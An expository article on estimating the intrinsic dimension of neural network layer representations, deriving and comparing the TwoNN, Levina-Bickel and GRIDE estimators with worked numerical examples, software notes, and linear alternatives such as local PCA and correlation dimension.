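# Measuring the intrinsic dimension of neural network representations across layers

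## What intrinsic dimension means for a layer of a network

The intrinsic dimension of a set of points is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point within the set. It can be far smaller than the number of coordinates in the surrounding space. For example, a ship's position at sea takes two numbers, latitude and longitude, although the surface of the sea curves through three-dimensional space. To measure intrinsic dimension in a neural network, researchers feed it many inputs, record the numbers each layer produces for each input, and estimate the intrinsic dimension of each layer's set of points. In trained networks the estimates usually fall between about 10 and 100, in layers with thousands of units, and they tend to rise and then fall from the first layer to the last.

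### Layers and representations

Each layer of a neural network takes in a list of numbers and computes a new list, which becomes the input to the next layer. In an image classifier, the first list holds the brightness of every pixel, and the last holds one score for each category. The lists in between hold the activations of the layers' units, one number per unit. The list that a layer produces for one input is that input's representation at that layer. A layer with 4,096 units represents each input as 4,096 numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space with 4,096 axes. The number of axes is called the ambient dimension. It equals the width of the layer, which the network's designer fixes before training.

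Intrinsic dimension describes a set of many such points. *Pre-processing and Compression* (2024), a study of image classifiers, defines this set as the outputs of the first *i* layers for inputs drawn from a dataset. The dimension therefore depends on both the layer and the source of inputs. Photographs of a single dog and photographs of everything on the internet will form different sets of points in the same layer.

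For language models, we must also choose which vectors to use as points. A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token has its own vector at every layer, so a text of 20 tokens yields 20 points per layer. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024) uses only the last token's vector. In a model that processes text from left to right, this is the only vector that can carry information about the whole text. With this last-token representation, each text yields one point per layer, as each image does.

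### Manifolds and the manifold hypothesis

A manifold is a set that looks like ordinary flat space when one zooms in far enough on any of its points. A wire bent into a coil is a one-dimensional manifold, because any short enough piece of it is nearly straight and a single number, the distance along the wire from one end, fixes a position on it. A sheet of paper is two-dimensional, even when rolled into a scroll, because the distances along the paper from its left and bottom edges still fix every point.

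The scroll also shows why counting directions is not enough. It extends along all three axes of the room, so a method that fits a flat surface to it gives three dimensions, even though the rolled sheet has only two. Cheng and colleagues say they chose a nonlinear estimator for this reason. Principal component analysis, the standard linear method, assumes flatness, but the set of representations may not be flat.

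According to the manifold hypothesis, many datasets with a high ambient dimension lie on or near a manifold of much lower dimension. As Cayton (2005) explains in *Algorithms for manifold learning*, a data point may have thousands of features and yet be a function of only a few underlying parameters. The usual argument for the hypothesis, given by Narayanan in *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis*, is that constraints on the process that generates the data limit its degrees of freedom. Suppose a fixed camera photographs a teapot on a turntable. Each picture has a million pixels, but the angle of the turntable determines all of them. As the teapot turns, the pictures trace a closed curve through a million-dimensional space in which almost every other point is a picture of static. A lamp that also moves along a rail adds a second dimension.

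The manifold hypothesis came out of research on dimensionality reduction. In *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, Schulte and Rügamer (2026) cite two works for it, a method for recovering the hidden coordinates of curved data (Tenenbaum, de Silva and Langford, 2000) and a mathematical treatment (Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan, 2016). It took on a larger role in deep learning. The number of examples needed to cover a region grows exponentially with its dimension, so learning from raw pixels would be infeasible if images filled the whole pixel space. Many researchers therefore explain part of the success of neural networks by the low dimension of their data. A looser version of the hypothesis puts the data on several disconnected manifolds, such as one for each category of image, which may differ in dimension. Researchers still dispute whether either version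 holds.

A layer's output is a function of the network's input, so if one angle determines the picture of the teapot, the same angle determines the picture's representation at every layer.

### Two definitions of dimension

Counting coordinates works for wires and paper. For a cloud of unknown shape a definition has to start from something measurable, and the one that matters most for neural networks starts from probability. Draw a ball of radius $r$ around a data point $x$, and ask how likely it is that another random data point falls inside. If the data lie along a wire, halving the radius halves that probability. On a sheet it falls to a quarter, and in a solid block to an eighth. The probability behaves like $r^d$, and the exponent $d$ is the pointwise dimension:

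$$d_\mu(x) = \lim_{r \to 0} \frac{\log \mu(B(x,r))}{\log r}$$

Here $B(x,r)$ is the ball and $\mu(B(x,r))$ is the probability inside it. If this probability equals $c\,r^d$ for some constant $c$, the fraction equals $d + \log c / \log r$, and the second term vanishes as the radius shrinks, leaving the exponent $d$. The pointwise dimension can differ from place to place. If half the data lie on a wire and half on a separate sheet, it is 1 on the wire and 2 on the sheet. When it takes the same value at almost every point, mathematicians call the distribution exact dimensional, and that value is the dimension of the whole distribution.

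The Hausdorff dimension, which dates from 1918, describes how a set fills space, without regard to probability. It is found by covering the set with small pieces, raising the diameter of each piece to a power $s$, and adding up the results. A square with sides of length 1 takes $n^2$ tiles of side $1/n$, so the sum scales like $n^{2-s}$. As the tiles get smaller, the sum goes to infinity if $s$ is below 2 and to zero if $s$ is above 2. The dimension is the value of $s$ where this behavior changes, which is 2 for the square. (The full definition allows pieces of any shape and minimizes the sum over all covers.) The dimension need not be a whole number, and for fractals it often is not. For the wire and the sheet together it is 2, because the Hausdorff dimension of a finite union is that of its highest-dimensional part.

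*A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* (Binnie, Dłotko and colleagues, 2025) lists several further definitions, including one based on counting equal boxes and one based on counting close pairs of points. All the definitions give the same number on a smooth manifold in Euclidean space, although those that involve probability also require the data to spread over the manifold without concentrating on a lower-dimensional subset. This agreement is why people can speak of "the" intrinsic dimension. If the representations do not form a smooth manifold, the definitions may disagree, and it matters which one an estimator is based on. Schulte and Rügamer show that the estimators most common in work on neural networks estimate the pointwise dimension.

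### Why a dataset has no dimension of its own

Both definitions depend on what happens as distances shrink to zero, but an experiment provides only a finite number of isolated points. Binnie and colleagues point out that one can always draw a single curve through every point of a dataset, which would make it one-dimensional, or treat the points themselves as a set of dimension zero. Any $N$ points also fit in a flat space of $N-1$ dimensions, as three points fit in a plane. The points alone do not determine which description is right. Applied literally to the dataset, the formula for pointwise dimension gives zero, because once the ball is too small to reach the nearest neighbour, it holds the same $1/N$ of the data however far it shrinks.

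A curve through ten thousand points seems too contrived to count as their manifold, since it must twist wildly and points that are close in space end up far apart along it. Limiting how sharply a manifold may bend would rule it out, but a dataset doesn't come with such a limit or with a record of which points really are neighbours. Binnie and colleagues conclude that only the support of the distribution behind the data, meaning the region over which its probability is spread, has an intrinsic dimension. An estimator uses a finite sample to estimate that dimension. It should at least be consistent, meaning that its estimate approaches the true value as the sample grows.

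An estimate of intrinsic dimension can be far off at a realistic sample size. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) gives an example in which one coordinate of a manifold is multiplied by a large factor. The result is like a ribbon a kilometre long and a centimetre wide. A thousand random points on it lie about a metre apart, too far apart to reveal the width, so an estimator will report one dimension even though the ribbon has two. Ten million points, about a millimetre apart, would reveal the second. It is therefore useful to distinguish the estimated dimension, which a study reports, from the intrinsic dimension, which it aims to measure.

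A language model has a finite vocabulary, so its possible inputs, however long, can be listed one by one, and so can their representations. Schulte and Rügamer observe that any such countable set has dimension zero under both definitions. For a language model, even the distribution behind the sample therefore has dimension zero in the strict sense, and an estimate of 20 can only describe how the number of neighbours grows with distance, over the range of distances that separate texts. Schulte and Rügamer hold that this argument does not apply to images.

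### Other quantities with the same name

Much of the deep learning literature on "intrinsic dimension" concerns a network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. There, a point is a complete setting of all the weights, and the intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions training needs. In *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018) start with a toy problem that has 1,000 weights in ten groups of 100, where the first group must sum to 1, the second to 2, and so on. These ten conditions leave a flat, 990-dimensional set of solutions, and they take the remaining 10 dimensions as the problem's intrinsic dimension. For real networks, they freeze a random starting point, pick $d$ random directions, train only along those, and raise $d$ until the network reaches 90% of its normal performance. A classifier of handwritten digits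 with 199,210 weights needed about 750 directions.

*Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) applied the procedure to pretrained models. The language model RoBERTa-Large needed only about 200 directions to reach 90% of its full performance at recognising paraphrases. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Prasad, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) still uses the term in this sense, for the fewest trainable parameters with which a model reaches a set accuracy on mathematics problems. Its figures range from 1.49 million to more than five billion, depending on the style of the worked solutions. Because these numbers describe training a model, they are not comparable with an intrinsic dimension of 20 for a layer's representations.

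*Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues, 2026) defines intrinsic dimension in weight space as the smallest $d$ for which a random $d$-dimensional plane is certain to hit the set of solutions. This is a codimension, meaning that it counts the dimensions the set leaves out. Adding solutions can lower it but never raise it, which is the opposite of how the dimension of a set of representations responds to added points.

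In a third usage, intrinsic dimension describes the path that the weights take during training. *Intrinsic Dimension, Persistent Homology and Generalization in Neural Networks* (Birdal, Lou and colleagues, 2021) treats the weight settings along this path as a possibly fractal set and derives a bound on the gap between training error and error on new data. The bound grows with the dimension of the path. *On the Limitations of Fractal Dimension as a Measure of Generalization* (Tan, García-Redondo and colleagues, 2024) later found that the learning rate could account for the correlation between this dimension and the gap at most batch sizes. It also found that for some networks the dimension did not reflect poor generalization caused by a deliberately bad starting point. *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold* (2023) also follows networks through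 training, but uses their predictions instead of their weights. In all of this work, each point represents a whole network at one moment in training, whereas in measurements of a layer the weights stay fixed and each point represents one input.

### What the measurement is for

Gong, Boddeti and Jain (2018), in *On the Intrinsic Dimensionality of Image Representations*, estimated that the 512-number representations of an image classifier had an intrinsic dimension of 19. They then trained a second network to compress each representation into 19 numbers. Accuracy on the ImageNet-100 benchmark fell from 83.4% to 77.0%, so the 19 numbers kept most, but not all, of what the classifier used. The loss was larger for a face-recognition network with an estimated dimension of 16, where the share of true matches accepted at a fixed rate of false ones dropped from 71% to 60%. Either the estimates were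 somewhat low or the compression was imperfect, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Estimates of intrinsic dimension do not grow in proportion to layer width. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports peak estimates of 19 to 22 in six language models with layers of 768 to 2,048 units. Cheng and colleagues found values on the order of 10 in layers of 4,096 units. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) reports that every estimate is orders of magnitude below the ambient dimension, which is more than 3,500.

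If a layer's width does not set its intrinsic dimension, something about the data or the computation presumably does, which is why researchers measure it layer by layer. A network that sorts photographs into categories has to discard lighting, pose and background somewhere, and a fall in dimension might show where. Cheng and colleagues hope to connect a layer's geometry with its function, and they interpret the layers of highest dimension in language models as the place where abstract linguistic processing happens. Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023), in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, want to use how the dimension changes across layers to find the layers richest in meaning without labelled data. Researchers also hope to judge a network from its internal representations. *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks* reports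 that the dimension of the last hidden layer predicts accuracy on test images.

All of these uses require the estimates to reflect a real property of the representations, though not necessarily their true dimension. Schulte and Rügamer accept the published profiles as measurements but deny that they show the intrinsic dimension. Their argument is based on how the estimators turn distances between neighbouring points into a number.

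## Estimating dimension from distances to nearest neighbours

Three related estimators recur in work on neural networks: TwoNN, the Levina-Bickel maximum-likelihood estimator, and GRIDE. Each takes the distances from every point to its closest neighbours and returns one number for the whole set. They share a starting point, which is that the probability inside a small ball grows like the radius to the power $d$. Levina and Bickel (2004), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension*, apply this to a finite sample. In slightly different notation from theirs,

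$$k \approx \rho\, V_d\, r_k^{\,d}$$

where $r_k$ is the distance from a chosen point to its $k$-th nearest neighbour, $\rho$ is the number of sample points per unit of volume near it, and $V_d$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions.

The distance to one neighbour cannot determine $d$, because the density $\rho$ is also unknown. Dividing the equation for the second neighbour by the equation for the first cancels the density and leaves $2 \approx (r_2/r_1)^d$. An estimate of $d$ from a single point is very rough, because the distances to its two nearest neighbours depend on chance. To combine the ratios from many points properly, we need to know how they vary.

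### The distribution of the ratio

*Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017) introduced TwoNN, which uses only the two nearest neighbours of each point. The derivation assumes that the density is constant around each point out to its second neighbour.

Draw one sphere around the point through its first neighbour and another through its second. In $d$ dimensions, the inner ball has volume $v_1 = V_d\, r_1^d$, and the shell between the two spheres has volume $v_2 = V_d (r_2^d - r_1^d)$. Both volumes are random. To find how they vary, take any region of volume $v$ and cut it into $n$ tiny cells, each of which holds a point with probability $\rho v/n$. The chance that every cell is empty is $(1 - \rho v/n)^n$, which tends to $e^{-\rho v}$ as the cells shrink. The inner ball is larger than $v$ exactly when a ball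 of volume $v$ around the point is empty, so

$$P(v_1 > v) = e^{-\rho v}$$

This is the exponential distribution, which also describes the waiting time for a bus when buses arrive at random, with volume here in place of time. The positions of points outside the first sphere don't depend on those inside it, so $v_2$ follows the same distribution and is independent of $v_1$.

Now let $\mu = r_2/r_1$. The definitions of the volumes give $v_2/v_1 = \mu^d - 1$. The probability that $v_2$ is more than $t$ times as large as $v_1$ is

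$$P(v_2 > t\,v_1) = \int_0^\infty \rho\, e^{-\rho v}\, e^{-\rho t v}\, dv = \frac{1}{1+t}$$

The density has dropped out. The ratio $\mu$ exceeds a value $m$ when $v_2/v_1$ exceeds $m^d - 1$, so $P(\mu > m) = m^{-d}$. Differentiating gives the density function of the ratio:

$$f(\mu) = d\,\mu^{-(d+1)}, \qquad \mu \ge 1$$

This is a Pareto distribution, whose only unknown is the dimension.

### From ratios to a dimension

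Maximum likelihood picks the value of $d$ that makes the observed ratios most probable. If the ratios from $N$ points are independent, the probability density of the whole set is the product of the individual ones, and its logarithm is

$$N \ln d - (d+1) \sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln \mu_i$$

The derivative with respect to $d$ is $N/d - \sum \ln \mu_i$, which is zero at

$$\hat d = \frac{N}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln \mu_i}$$

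The estimate is therefore the reciprocal of the average logarithm of the ratio.

Suppose five points have the ratios 1.05, 1.10, 1.20, 1.02 and 1.15. Their natural logarithms are 0.0488, 0.0953, 0.1823, 0.0198 and 0.1398, which sum to 0.4860. The estimated dimension is five divided by 0.4860, or about 10.3.

Five points are far too few for a precise estimate. Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2022), in *The generalized ratios intrinsic dimension estimator*, show that dividing $N-1$ rather than $N$ by the sum makes the estimate unbiased under the model, which lowers it here to 8.2. Their 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to 21. The standard error is roughly $d/\sqrt{N}$, so with 10,000 points it falls to about 1% of the dimension, and the choice between $N$ and $N-1$ makes a negligible difference. This standard error covers only sampling error and assumes that the ratios are independent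 and follow the Pareto distribution.

Facco and colleagues originally fitted a line instead of using the maximum-likelihood formula. Since $P(\mu > m) = m^{-d}$, a plot of $-\ln P(\mu > m)$ against $\ln m$ is a straight line through the origin with slope $d$. They sorted the ratios, estimated $P(\mu > m)$ at each from its rank, and fitted the slope. The largest of the five ratios above has an estimated probability of zero, whose logarithm is infinite, so it has to be left out. The other four give a slope of 10.9.

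In larger samples, they discard the highest 10% of ratios, because a few points whose second neighbour is unusually far away can tilt the fitted line. They tested this on sets of 2,500 points. For a 14-dimensional cube whose opposite faces they joined to remove its edges, the estimate was 14.09 with all the points and 13.91 after the cut. For a sheet rolled into a scroll, it was 2.01 either way. For a 20-dimensional set with many outliers, the cut raised the estimate from 6.05 to 22.16. The DADApy software, described below, offers both the line fit and maximum likelihood as TwoNN, so two studies that report a TwoNN estimate may have computed it differently.

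### Typical ratios in low and high dimensions

Half of the ratios lie above the median, so the median $m$ satisfies $m^{-d} = 1/2$. This gives $m = 2^{1/d}$, which agrees with the rough argument from doubling the volume.

| Dimension | Median ratio of second to first distance |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 |
| 20 | 1.035 |
| 100 | 1.007 |

On a two-dimensional sheet, a point's second-nearest neighbour is typically 41% farther away than its nearest. In 20 dimensions it is only 3.5% farther, and in 100 dimensions 0.7%. The gap shrinks because almost all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies just under its surface, so a slightly larger radius is enough to include another point.

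Distinguishing between high dimensions therefore depends on very small differences. Going from 100 dimensions to 110 lowers the median ratio from 1.0070 to 1.0063. An error of half a percent in one distance would hardly affect an estimate near 2, but would be almost as large as the whole effect near 100. High dimensions also make it harder to satisfy the assumption of constant density, because a fixed number of points has to cover a much larger volume and the neighbours lie farther away. (The resulting bias, which is usually downwards, is a matter for the choice of scale.)

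Dividing $\ln 2$ by the logarithm of the median ratio also gives a quick estimate, which *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (2026) includes in its account of TwoNN. The median of the five ratios is 1.10, so the estimate is 7.3, compared with 10.3 from maximum likelihood and 10.9 from the line. With thousands of points, the three should nearly agree. If they don't, the ratios probably don't follow the Pareto distribution.

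### Why the size of the activations does not matter

Multiplying every distance by the same factor $c$ leaves the ratio $r_2/r_1$ unchanged, which makes the estimates comparable between layers. One layer may produce activations ten times as large as the layer before it, so that the distances between its representations are also about ten times as large, but this difference in scale does not change the estimate. The density cancels for a similar reason, since packing the points more tightly by a constant factor shortens $r_1$ and $r_2$ in the same proportion.

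Stretching only some of the axes does change the ratios, because it can change which points are neighbours and their relative distances. The long ribbon described earlier, which looks one-dimensional in a small sample, is an extreme case.

Raising the distances to a power also changes the estimated dimension. Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2021), in *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, prove that if $\mu$ follows a Pareto distribution with dimension $d$, then $\mu^q$ follows a Pareto distribution with dimension $d/q$. A program that finds neighbours by squared distance and passes the squared distances to the estimator without taking the root will therefore halve every estimate.

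### The Levina-Bickel estimator

A single ratio gives a very poor estimate of the dimension around one point. In the example, the five points would separately give estimates from 5.5 to 50. The Levina-Bickel estimator uses the distances to the first $k$ neighbours and can give a usable value at each point.

Levina and Bickel model the neighbours of a point as a Poisson process, with distance from the point in place of time. The rate at distance $t$ is $\rho\, V_d\, d\, t^{d-1}$, which is the density multiplied by the surface area of a sphere of radius $t$. They maximize the likelihood over both the density and the dimension, and the density again drops out of the dimension estimate.

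*Manifold-adaptive dimension estimation revisited* (2020) reaches essentially the same formula by a shorter route. Fix the distance to the $k$-th neighbour. If the density is constant, the other $k-1$ neighbours are scattered uniformly inside the ball of that radius. Each of them lies within a fraction $s$ of the radius with probability $s^d$, which means that the logarithm of $r_k$ divided by its distance is exponential with mean $1/d$. Averaging the $k-1$ logarithms estimates $1/d$, and the reciprocal estimates $d$:

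$$\hat d_k(x) = \left[ \frac{1}{k-1} \sum_{j=1}^{k-1} \ln \frac{r_k(x)}{r_j(x)} \right]^{-1}$$

For instance, suppose the first four neighbours of a point lie at distances 0.80, 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00. The logarithms of 1.00/0.80, 1.00/0.90 and 1.00/0.95 are 0.223, 0.105 and 0.051. They add up to 0.380, so the estimated dimension is $3/0.380$, or about 7.9. With $k=2$ the sum has only one term, and the formula becomes $1/\ln\mu$.

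The estimate at one point is still noisy. Levina and Bickel calculate that its variance is about $d^2/(k-3)$, so with $k = 20$ neighbours the standard deviation is about 24% of the dimension. They therefore average over all the points, and then over every $k$ from 10 to 20. They also suggest averaging within clusters when the dimension may differ between them.

Using more neighbours requires a stronger assumption, because the density must be roughly constant and the manifold nearly flat as far as the $k$-th neighbour. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux (2025) explain in *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* that flatness matters because many estimators replace a small piece of the manifold with its tangent space at the chosen point, and this approximation gets worse farther from the point. In theory, a large enough sample avoids this problem, because $k$ can grow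 while the neighbourhoods still shrink. Binnie and colleagues note that some proofs of consistency require $k$ to go to infinity while $k/N$ goes to zero.

Levina and Bickel tried their method on 698 computer-generated pictures of a face, each with 4,096 pixels, in which only the lighting and two angles of the head varied. Three numbers determine each picture, so the set has at most three dimensions if the pictures change smoothly with those numbers. The estimate was 4.3. Levina and Bickel argue that this is reasonable because a flat picture loses part of the three-dimensional scene and it takes more than one basic view to represent every pose, but the excess is more likely an estimation error. Facco and colleagues later got 3.5 with TwoNN on the same collection.

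### The MacKay-Ghahramani correction

Levina and Bickel combine the estimates from different points by taking their ordinary mean. In an online comment from 2005, David MacKay and Zoubin Ghahramani objected that this is not what maximum likelihood prescribes when all the points share one dimension. One should average the inverses of the estimates, then invert the result:

$$\hat d_k = \frac{N(k-1)}{\displaystyle\sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{j=1}^{k-1} \ln \frac{r_k(x_i)}{r_j(x_i)}}$$

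The five ratios used earlier show how much this can matter. With $k=2$, the separate estimates are 20.5, 10.5, 5.5, 50.5 and 7.2, and their ordinary mean is 18.8. The one point with a ratio of 1.02, whose estimate is 50.5, greatly raises this mean. The corrected formula gives 10.3, the same as TwoNN, because the two formulas are identical at $k=2$.

Adding more points would not fix this. Levina and Bickel calculate that the expected value of an estimate at one point is $(k-1)/(k-2)$ times the true dimension. This factor is infinite at $k=2$ and equals 2 at $k=3$. It falls to 1.13 at $k=10$ and 1.06 at $k=20$, so in the range they recommend, the ordinary mean is 6% to 13% too high from this cause alone. They mention that dividing by $k-2$ instead of $k-1$ would remove the error, but they leave this correction out of their main formula because the error vanishes as $k$ grows. With the corrected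 formula, the excess is negligible at any $k$ once there are many points.

The correction requires no extra computation, and later work has largely adopted it. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) presents it alongside the original, and *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) uses it for comparisons, labelled only "MLE". Since that label can mean either version, a study with a small $k$ needs to state which one it used.

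*Regularized Maximum Likelihood for Intrinsic Dimension Estimation* (2012) objects that the correction assumes independent neighbourhoods, "which is clearly incorrect". Neighbourhoods are indeed dependent, since two nearby points share many of their neighbours and have the same $r_1$ if each is the other's nearest neighbour. If neighbourhoods were independent, using $k$ neighbours would improve precision as much as using TwoNN with $k-1$ times as many points, but overlap makes the real gain smaller.

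Treating the points as independent seems to do only modest harm in practice. In Levina and Bickel's simulations with normally distributed data, the standard deviation they calculated for their estimator under this assumption was between 0.7 and 1.3 times the actual one. TwoNN has the same weakness in a milder form. Denti and colleagues found a small but persistent bias in it even on data generated to fit the model, and they think correlation between nearby points is the most likely cause.

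### GRIDE

GRIDE, short for generalized ratios intrinsic dimension estimator, returns to one ratio per point but takes it from more distant neighbours. Denti and colleagues derive it for any two neighbours, and in their experiments they use the distance to the $2k$-th divided by the distance to the $k$-th:

$$\mu_k = \frac{r_{2k}}{r_k}$$

The derivation follows that of TwoNN, with bundles of shells in place of single ones. The ball that reaches to the $k$-th neighbour consists of $k$ successive volumes, and the region from there to the $2k$-th neighbour consists of another $k$. All $2k$ volumes are independent and exponential if the density is constant. The outer total divided by the inner total is $R = \mu_k^d - 1$, and the ratio of two such sums has the density function

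$$g(R) = \frac{R^{k-1}}{B(k,k)\,(1+R)^{2k}}$$

where $B(k,k) = ((k-1)!)^2/(2k-1)!$ is a constant that makes the total probability equal to 1. Rewriting this in terms of the distances gives

$$f(\mu_k) = \frac{d\,(\mu_k^d - 1)^{k-1}}{B(k,k)\;\mu_k^{(2k-1)d+1}}, \qquad \mu_k > 1$$

With $k=1$ it becomes the TwoNN density, $d\,\mu^{-(d+1)}$.

The inner and outer totals follow the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the larger. The median of $R$ is therefore 1, and the median of $\mu_k$ is $2^{1/d}$ for every $k$. The spread of $\mu_k$ narrows as $k$ grows, so each point contributes more information about the dimension. In 20 dimensions, half of all ratios fall between 1.014 and 1.072 when $k=1$, and between 1.029 and 1.042 when $k=16$.

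There is no closed formula for the estimate. Multiplying the densities for all $N$ points, taking the logarithm and setting its derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{N}{d} + (k-1)\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\mu_{k,i}^{\,d}\,\ln \mu_{k,i}}{\mu_{k,i}^{\,d} - 1} - (2k-1)\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln \mu_{k,i} = 0$$

The log-likelihood has a single peak, so the equation has only one solution. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* finds it by repeatedly halving the interval from 0.001 to 1,000, which takes a fraction of a second.

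The main advantage of GRIDE over TwoNN is control over the scale. TwoNN can examine larger distances only by discarding data, because the neighbours in a random subsample are farther apart. Denti and colleagues compared the two methods on 5,000 points along a spiral in three-dimensional space, with noise added to all three coordinates. The spiral itself has dimension 1. On the full set, TwoNN gave an estimate of 2.99, because over such short distances the noise scatters the points in every direction. Reducing the sample to five points (0.1%) lowered the estimate to 1.71, with a 95% interval from 0.69 to 4.37. GRIDE used the 750th and 1,500th neighbours in the full set and gave an estimate of 0.997, with an interval from 0.996 to 0.998.

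An estimate with a narrow interval can still be wrong. At the 250th and 500th neighbours, GRIDE returned 1.56 for the same spiral, with an interval from 1.557 to 1.562. The interval reflects only sampling error at the chosen scale, while the error here comes from the scale itself.

GRIDE uses only the distances from each point to its $k$-th and $2k$-th neighbours. The corrected Levina-Bickel formula would also use the distances to the other neighbours up to the $2k$-th, which would make it more precise under ideal conditions for the same size of neighbourhood. Denti and colleagues prefer GRIDE on real data because, with only two distances per point, the ratios from different points are less likely to share neighbours. In their tests on noisy data, GRIDE's estimates also fell towards the true dimension faster than the Levina-Bickel estimates as the neighbourhoods grew.

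GRIDE requires the density to be nearly uniform up to the $2k$-th neighbour, which is stricter than TwoNN's assumption that it is uniform up to the second. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026), which applies GRIDE to language and speech models, instead describes it as relaxing TwoNN's assumption. Denti and colleagues accept the stricter requirement in exchange for resistance to noise. *Scale adaptive and robust intrinsic dimension estimation via optimal neighbourhood identification* (2024) likewise notes that TwoNN has the advantage of a weaker assumption, and proposes a version of GRIDE that chooses $k$ for each point to suit the density around it.

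### Computing cost and software

For all of these methods, finding the neighbours takes most of the computation. Comparing every pair among 10,000 representations requires about 50 million distances, and in a layer of 4,096 units each distance involves 4,096 subtractions. Facco and colleagues point out that with specialized search methods, which avoid comparing every pair, the time to find the first few neighbours grows only slightly faster than the number of points. TwoNN needs two neighbours per point, Levina-Bickel needs $k$, and GRIDE needs $2k$, so a GRIDE estimate at a large scale requires a longer search and more memory.

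Denti and colleagues timed GRIDE against three more elaborate estimators on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, which are small photographs with 3,072 numbers each. The slowest, GeoMLE, which adds a correction for uneven density to the Levina-Bickel formula, took 21 times as long as GRIDE, and the fastest of the three took 1.4 times as long.

DADApy, a free Python package, includes both TwoNN and GRIDE. Glielmo, Macocco and colleagues (2022) report that it can analyse a million points on an ordinary laptop within minutes. The user loads a table with one row per point, calculates the distances up to a chosen neighbour, such as the 100th, and calls the estimator. The package also accepts distances calculated elsewhere. Calculating the distances can become the bottleneck when each point has more than about 10,000 coordinates. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level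 Visual Perception* (2026) used DADApy's version of GRIDE to measure the intrinsic dimension of language models' layers. *intRinsic* (2021) describes an R package with functions for both estimators.

Another Python package, scikit-dimension, includes TwoNN, the Levina-Bickel estimator and many other kinds of methods, and Binnie and colleagues have since added more. In *scikit-dimension* (2021), Bac, Mirkes and colleagues ran 19 estimators on 521 datasets, most of them real. They first removed duplicate rows, which can cause problems for some methods. In TwoNN, for example, a duplicate's nearest neighbour is at distance zero, so the ratio of its neighbour distances is undefined.

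In their results, TwoNN and the Levina-Bickel estimator belonged to the same group of methods, whose estimates tended to rise and fall together across datasets. This is expected, since both derive from the same model of randomly scattered points with constant local density. Agreement between them is therefore only weak evidence that an estimate is correct, because a sample that violates the model may cause errors in both.

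## Other estimators and linear measures of spread

Unlike TwoNN, the Levina-Bickel estimator and GRIDE, some estimators use properties of the sample such as the directions in which neighbours lie or the length of a network that joins every point. Studies of neural networks also report linear measures, which are often called dimensions but describe how widely the points spread.

### Local principal component analysis

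Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which a cloud of points varies most, then the perpendicular direction in which it varies most, and so on. The variances along these directions are the eigenvalues $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$ of the cloud's covariance matrix. PCA finds three directions with large variance on a whole scroll but only two on a small, nearly flat patch of it. Local PCA takes the $k$ nearest neighbours of each point, counts the large eigenvalues in each neighbourhood, and takes the mean or median of the counts.

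*HomID* (Das, Iosue and Albert, 2025) explains why small patches work. In a neighbourhood of radius $r$, the variance along each direction of a $d$-dimensional manifold is about $r^2/(d+2)$, while the variance that bending adds in other directions grows like $r^4$. Halving the radius therefore divides the variance along the manifold by 4 and the variance due to bending by 16.

The eigenvalues often decline gradually, so the user has to decide which ones are large. The table gives three common rules for deciding, with results that Binnie and colleagues obtained using 5,000 points, 80 neighbours and the default settings of scikit-dimension.

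| Rule | Estimate $\hat d$ | Sphere, true dimension 10 | Curved manifold, true dimension 12 | Flat space, true dimension 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare with the largest eigenvalue | number of $\lambda_u > 0.05\,\lambda_1$ | 10.5 | 23.3 | 20.0 |
| Share of variance | fewest components that explain 95% | 6.7 | 12.3 | 9.9 |
| Largest gap | $u$ that maximizes $\lambda_u/\lambda_{u+1}$ | 8.0 | 20.5 | 16.8 |

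No rule gives a close estimate on all three sets. Local PCA also cannot give an estimate above $k$, since $k$ neighbours span at most $k$ directions around a point. An estimate close to $k$ suggests that the neighbourhoods are too small.

### Correlation dimension

Correlation dimension comes from the study of chaotic systems. It uses the fraction of all pairs of points that lie within a distance $r$ of each other:

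$$C(r) = \frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i<j} \mathbf{1}\big[\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert < r\big]$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a close pair and 0 for any other. For small $r$ this fraction grows like $r^d$, so the slope of $\log C(r)$ against $\log r$ estimates the dimension. With two radii the estimate is

$$\hat d = \frac{\log C(r_2) - \log C(r_1)}{\log r_2 - \log r_1}$$

If 0.1% of pairs lie within a distance of 1 and 0.8% within a distance of 2, the estimate is $\log 8/\log 2 = 3$.

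The full plot is often more useful than a single slope. *Accurate Estimation of the Intrinsic Dimension Using Graph Distances* (Granata and Carnevale, 2016) gives an example with 10,000 points scattered over a square, with slight noise added perpendicular to it. The slope was 3 at distances shorter than the noise and 2 at longer ones. At still longer distances it fell below 2, because points near the edge of the square have neighbours on only one side.

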